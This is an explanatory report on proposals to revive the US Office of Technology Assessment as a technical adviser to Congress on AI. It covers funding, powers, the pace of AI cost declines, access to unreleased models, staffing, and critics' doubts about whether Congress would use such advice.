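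The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint that OTA's reports arrived after the vote. It also brings the office's work closer to the quick replies that CRS already provides. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* says that the office would also do long assessments, whereas GAO mostly evaluates existing programmes and CRS has to cover every subject before Congress. That fairly describes most of GAO, but it omits STAA, the part that would overlap most with the new office.

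Visiting experts would bring in current knowledge at low cost, but they could rarely stay long enough to finish a long study if such studies still took as long as OTA's did. The office would need enough permanent staff to finish their studies, and without a stated budget nobody can tell whether it would have them.

The new office might keep the powers of the 1972 Act, including the Board's power to subpoena documents. Rep. Takano's earlier bill, the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), would have amended that law instead of replacing it, so any power it left untouched would have survived. The same would be true of H.R. 10946 if it takes the same form. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists says that both parties would share in governing the office, which suggests that some form of bipartisan board would remain. In public, the sponsors have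 focused on expertise and said little about powers to compel evidence.

Funding is a separate problem, and on 19 November a coalition of think tanks and academics asked congressional leaders to deal with it first. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), whose signatories include Graves, Kosar and Schuman, requests $20 million to restart OTA, possibly as early as December, when the stopgap expires. The letter puts OTA's last full-year budget at $48 million in today's dollars, so the request is about two-fifths of that and more than three times the $6 million that House Democrats had been seeking. It is also less than 0.3 per cent of the House's $7.3 billion bill for Congress.

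The signatories argue that "culture, focus, and mission" prevent GAO and CRS from replacing OTA. They cite no request that either agency failed to answer, so this is a judgement about the institutions, not a finding about STAA's work. Their argument about procedure is stronger, because Takano's bill would modernise the office without funding it. They want Congress to pursue funding and the new law at the same time, and to let the restarted office recommend changes to its own powers.

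If Congress provided the money first, the office would open under the 1972 rules, and ordinary members would again have no right to request a study. H.R. 10946 lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Takano will have to start over if neither chamber acts before then.

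## What do writers on AI governance conclude from it?

Most writers who bring up OTA in the AI debate want Congress to have a similar office again. They usually complain that members are writing AI rules while getting much of their information from the companies that would have to follow them. Others see OTA as a warning that an adviser funded by Congress can lose its funding.

### The case for an independent adviser

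Kate Kohn, in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), points to draft bills that AI companies' lobbyists were circulating in Congress that October. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. To judge this bill, a legislator needs to know whether anyone can foresee such harms before a model's release, and which serious harms fall below these thresholds. Kohn worries that the only people available to answer these questions may be the lobbyists who brought the bill.

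According to Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, six of the biggest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which works out to about 360 lobbyists. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Those totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, but Meta's alone exceeds the $20 million that a coalition of think tanks now wants for restarting OTA.

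Moran is less reliable on the history. He calls OTA "a resounding success" that infuriated conservatives, and says its closure advanced "deference to private industry". But a Republican led the House effort to save the office, and the majority's main public argument for closing it was that Congress should cut its own budget. Moran's point about lobbyists still stands without this account.

Grant Tudor, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal for a Congressional Futures Office, now also argues for reviving OTA in the age of AI (Tudor 2026, *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*).

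Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, values OTA because it could advise Congress on a technology before special interests had grown around it "like barnacles" (*Congress lost partner in tech policy to its detriment*, Tech Policy Lab, 2025). Judging by the lobbying figures, it is too late to do that for today's AI systems. His argument works better for technologies that have no industry yet, but OTA's record on those is mixed because it mostly answered questions that committees already had.

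*AI policy must fail gracefully*, a 2026 essay in Asterisk, argues that AI policy should keep working when part of the government does not, just as a well-designed aircraft can still land after an engine fails. US policy is fragile because it has relied heavily on the executive branch. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, lasted only until the first week of the next administration. A technical adviser inside Congress, as OTA was, would survive a change of president and could help members judge model capabilities, safety risks and proposed limits on computing power.

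The essay also proposes extending the same help to the states. State attorneys general do much of the law enforcement against AI companies, but most lack the staff to evaluate the products. Congress could fund a technical assistance network, based at the Federal Trade Commission and open on neutral terms to state enforcers, regulators and courts. The essay concedes that this would probably need a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress. Basing the network at the commission also conflicts with the aim of relying less on the executive, since the president appoints the commission's leaders.

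The essay suggests that writing such bodies into law may help them last. OTA's history only partly supports this. The office worked under six presidents, but its statute did not protect it from a new majority in Congress.

### The warning

Kevin Kosar and Will Rinehart drew nearly opposite warnings from OTA's closure in a 2019 essay exchange, Cato Unbound's *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap*. Kosar, who supports reviving the office, thinks it annoyed too many members of Congress. He wrote that support agencies bring inconvenient facts to light, and that OTA did so when some Republicans already saw it as a Democratic project because of its first director and Senator Kennedy's influence. Rinehart, then at the American Action Forum, a think tank, argued in *The Political Economy of Expertise* that OTA's caution had left it with few enemies but also no constituency to defend it. He expected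 a revived office to be cut again.

The record fits Rinehart better. OTA kept its funding for eleven years after its 1984 missile-defence paper, which suggests that unwelcome findings alone were not enough to close it. Erica Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, treats OTA's refusal to withdraw that paper as a test the office passed, and notes that the Associated Press called it a "nonpartisan player" in a 1988 headline. Still, the two dangers can combine, because an office with few users has few defenders when a finding gives offence.

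Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, gives partisanship more weight. The management writer Peter Drucker had predicted that the office would be a fiasco. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Blair said that observers at the time doubted such an agency could survive in a highly partisan setting. He conceded that they were arguably right in the end, though OTA had coped reasonably well for 23 years.

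Goldman's remedy for OTA's lack of users is "boundary spanning", which means following both the research and the legislative calendar so that staff know what evidence would be useful and when. Her group of practitioners found that good boundary spanners also build relationships through which questions get back to researchers. This would make an office more useful, but also more likely to cause controversy. Kosar, who used to work at CRS, wrote that CRS had tried to avoid controversy by making its work less salient. An AI office would be tempted to do the same, because an analysis showing that a bill's safety threshold would miss dangerous models is most useful while the bill is pending, which is also when it would most annoy the bill's sponsors.

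### How fast AI changes during a study

OTA's full reports took about 18 to 24 months, and AI prices can fall a long way in that time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall about 47-fold during an 18-month study, so a task that cost a dollar at the start would cost about two cents when the report came out. Over 24 months, the fall would be 169-fold.

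Some prices have fallen even faster. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell about 725-fold in under 18 months.

Any finding about who can afford a given capability would therefore go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on preparing governments to regulate AI, argues that this limit would have been more or less obsolete within months. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its R1 system. That figure understates the full cost because it leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is wide enough to support the argument.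 An OTA report that offered a fixed dollar limit as a policy option could have been out of date by the time it was published.

Many questions about AI do not depend on this year's prices. An 18-month study could still examine who should pay when an AI system causes harm, which agencies have the legal power to act, or how well other industries' rules protect employees who report dangers. To account for falling prices, it could also estimate how cheap a capability would have to become before a small criminal group could use it. Readers could compare that estimate with the current price.

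A parliamentary office can also work faster than OTA usually did. Germany kept its equivalent, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Transformer. At Epoch's rate, costs fall about 3.6-fold in six months, so a report finished that quickly would be much less out of date than one on OTA's usual schedule. This single example suggests that OTA's long schedules were a choice that a new office could avoid, though it is no evidence that the report's speed led German legislators to better decisions. Kosar proposed in 2019 that a revived OTA spend less time on long studies and keep a modest staff who could call on a network of outside experts when something urgent came up. The October 2026 bill also favors speed, with a two-week deadline for answering questions.

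### Access to unreleased models

Companies that build AI hold some of the most important evidence about it. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on designing AI governance institutions, warns that bodies unable to verify technical claims give influence to the people making those claims. Companies can become policymakers' only source on what the technology can do, and can shape the rules to suit themselves.

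An office with OTA's subpoena power could learn some of what a company leaves out of its public statements. For an unreleased model, it might obtain internal test results, security plans and incident records, and testimony from the engineers who ran the tests. The power would not be easy to use, since a majority on a Board split evenly between the parties needs votes from both.

If a company had never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, a subpoena would also have produced no results. OTA had no laboratory, so its analysts could not have run the test themselves. They might have hired an independent evaluator, but the company would probably have had to agree to the test, because the subpoena power covered documents and witnesses, not access to a working model.

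OTA's right to information from federal agencies could be more useful, provided the agencies had something to share. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to tell the Commerce Department their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. An office like OTA could have asked the department for those reports. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

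The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested frontier models before release, sometimes together, to find out what the models can do. An adviser to Congress would do a different job. It would use results like theirs to work out the choices legislators face, such as whether existing law allows the government to delay a release and what the drawbacks of a delay would be. It could also question whether the testers had looked for the right dangers. The American centre is part of the executive branch, so if Congress relied on it alone, Congress would again depend on the executive branch, as Emilio Daddario complained it did in 1970.

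### Talent and cost

Winter and Bullock write that private employers can pay AI experts orders of magnitude more than the government does. Britain has exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits, and Congress could do the same for a new office. In the 2019 exchange, Berin Szóka, the founder of the think tank TechFreedom, argued for paying experienced congressional staff market salaries, even though some could earn several times what a lawmaker makes by working elsewhere. Kosar asked whether Congress had the means to keep such people, given what industry offers.

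By 2026 Kosar had a more modest aim. He told Transformer that a congressional office would not attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but could hire staff who knew far more than the average legislator. That standard is reasonable for an office that interprets other people's tests, but would be too low for one that had to design its own.

Zach Graves, Kosar's co-author on the 2018 proposal to reopen OTA, estimates that an equivalent office would cost close to $100 million a year today. That is about twice OTA's last full-year budget, adjusted for inflation, and five times the $20 million requested in the coalition letter he signed in November. The $20 million might pay for a start, but by his estimate it would not pay for a full replacement. He also thinks the office would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s.

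For now, privately funded fellowships fill part of the gap. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career staff through a conservative AI fellowship. Samuel Hammond, its director of AI policy, says technical talent is scarce in Congress generally, "but especially on the right".

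Critics object that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. A link does not prove that a fellow's advice is slanted, and Transformer gives no example of slanted advice. But a fellow may advise a single office in private, without the outside review that OTA's drafts went through. The October 2026 bill would raise a similar concern because it would allow staff on leave from industry, although they would work alongside permanent colleagues.

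Kohn calls TechCongress a good start. Kosar also sees the fellowships as broadly positive, especially when fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress should rely on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself.

### Would Congress use better advice?

Rinehart's main objection in 2019 would apply even to a fast, well-funded OTA. The case for OTA assumes that congressional offices would use technical knowledge to make law if they had it, and he doubted this. Drawing on the political scientists Gary Lee Malecha and Daniel Reagan, he argued that 24-hour news and social media had pushed those offices towards communication and away from policy analysis.

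Rinehart's example was a hearing with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Republican members pressed Pichai about bias against conservatives in search results and asked little about the company's data collection, which reporters took as a sign of ignorance. Rinehart thought the members cared about how they appeared in those results. If so, a briefing on search algorithms would not have changed their questions. The example is weaker as evidence about lawmaking, because members perform for the cameras at hearings. Committee staff, who were among OTA's main users, do much of their work in private. Rinehart described his points as reasons for ambivalence about OTA, not as decisive objections.

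Betsy Wright Hawkings, a former chief of staff who had worked in Congress for seven years before OTA closed, was harsher. She called its impact "overly romanticized" and wrote that most rank-and-file members did not know it existed. Other accounts also describe its reach as narrow. She also blamed OTA for failing to modernise Congress's computers, which was never its job. She thought a new office should build tools for serving constituents. Kosar replied that OTA could advise on such tools, but that Congress's administrative offices should run them. An adviser who pushed members to change their software, Kosar argued, would provoke a backlash.

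Szóka accepted a role for OTA but cared more about committee staff. By his rough count, fewer than ten subcommittee staff in each chamber oversaw the Federal Communications Commission, which had 1,454 employees, and they also oversaw other agencies. Kosar did not oppose hiring more experts for committees, but warned that committee staff tend to leave quickly and are expected to support their party's agenda. He also doubted that GAO, whose culture he compared to an accounting firm's, could consistently produce timely work on technology. GAO's technology team was new then. It has since more than doubled to over 100 people, and Kosar now calls the team "better than nothing".

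Rinehart predicted that Congress would cut a revived OTA again. Kosar answered that every support agency faces that risk. He added that neither party now holds Congress for long, so a new office would have good reason not to side with either, and that quick answers to members' questions would win it allies. This is a fair reply about survival, but it doesn't address the claim that congressional offices have lost interest in analysis, which Rinehart developed only in a later essay.

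Kornberg and Kinsella (2023), in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, cite a 2016 survey in which 81 per cent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", while only 24 per cent were "very satisfied" with what they had. Staff can easily say that expertise matters, though, and their answers are not evidence of how often they would change a bill because of it.

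AI may have increased the demand since then. Hammond says congressional aides now come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" but has given them no further direction. His organisation trains such aides, so he is likely to meet the ones who want help. These aides also seem to need a quick introduction more than a long assessment.

Kosar has become less hopeful about Congress. He told Transformer that Congress could fund its support agencies at whatever level it liked, but does not seem to want to. Voters often assume that Congress is already overstaffed, so few politicians will argue for spending more on it.

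*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper on AI and government agencies, suggests making expert help easier for Congress to use. A revived OTA or Congress's existing support agencies could maintain AI tools that learn each member's interests and flag relevant new regulations. This could reduce the work of overseeing federal agencies, but the paper concedes that AI cannot fix Congress's shortage of attention or its political dysfunction.
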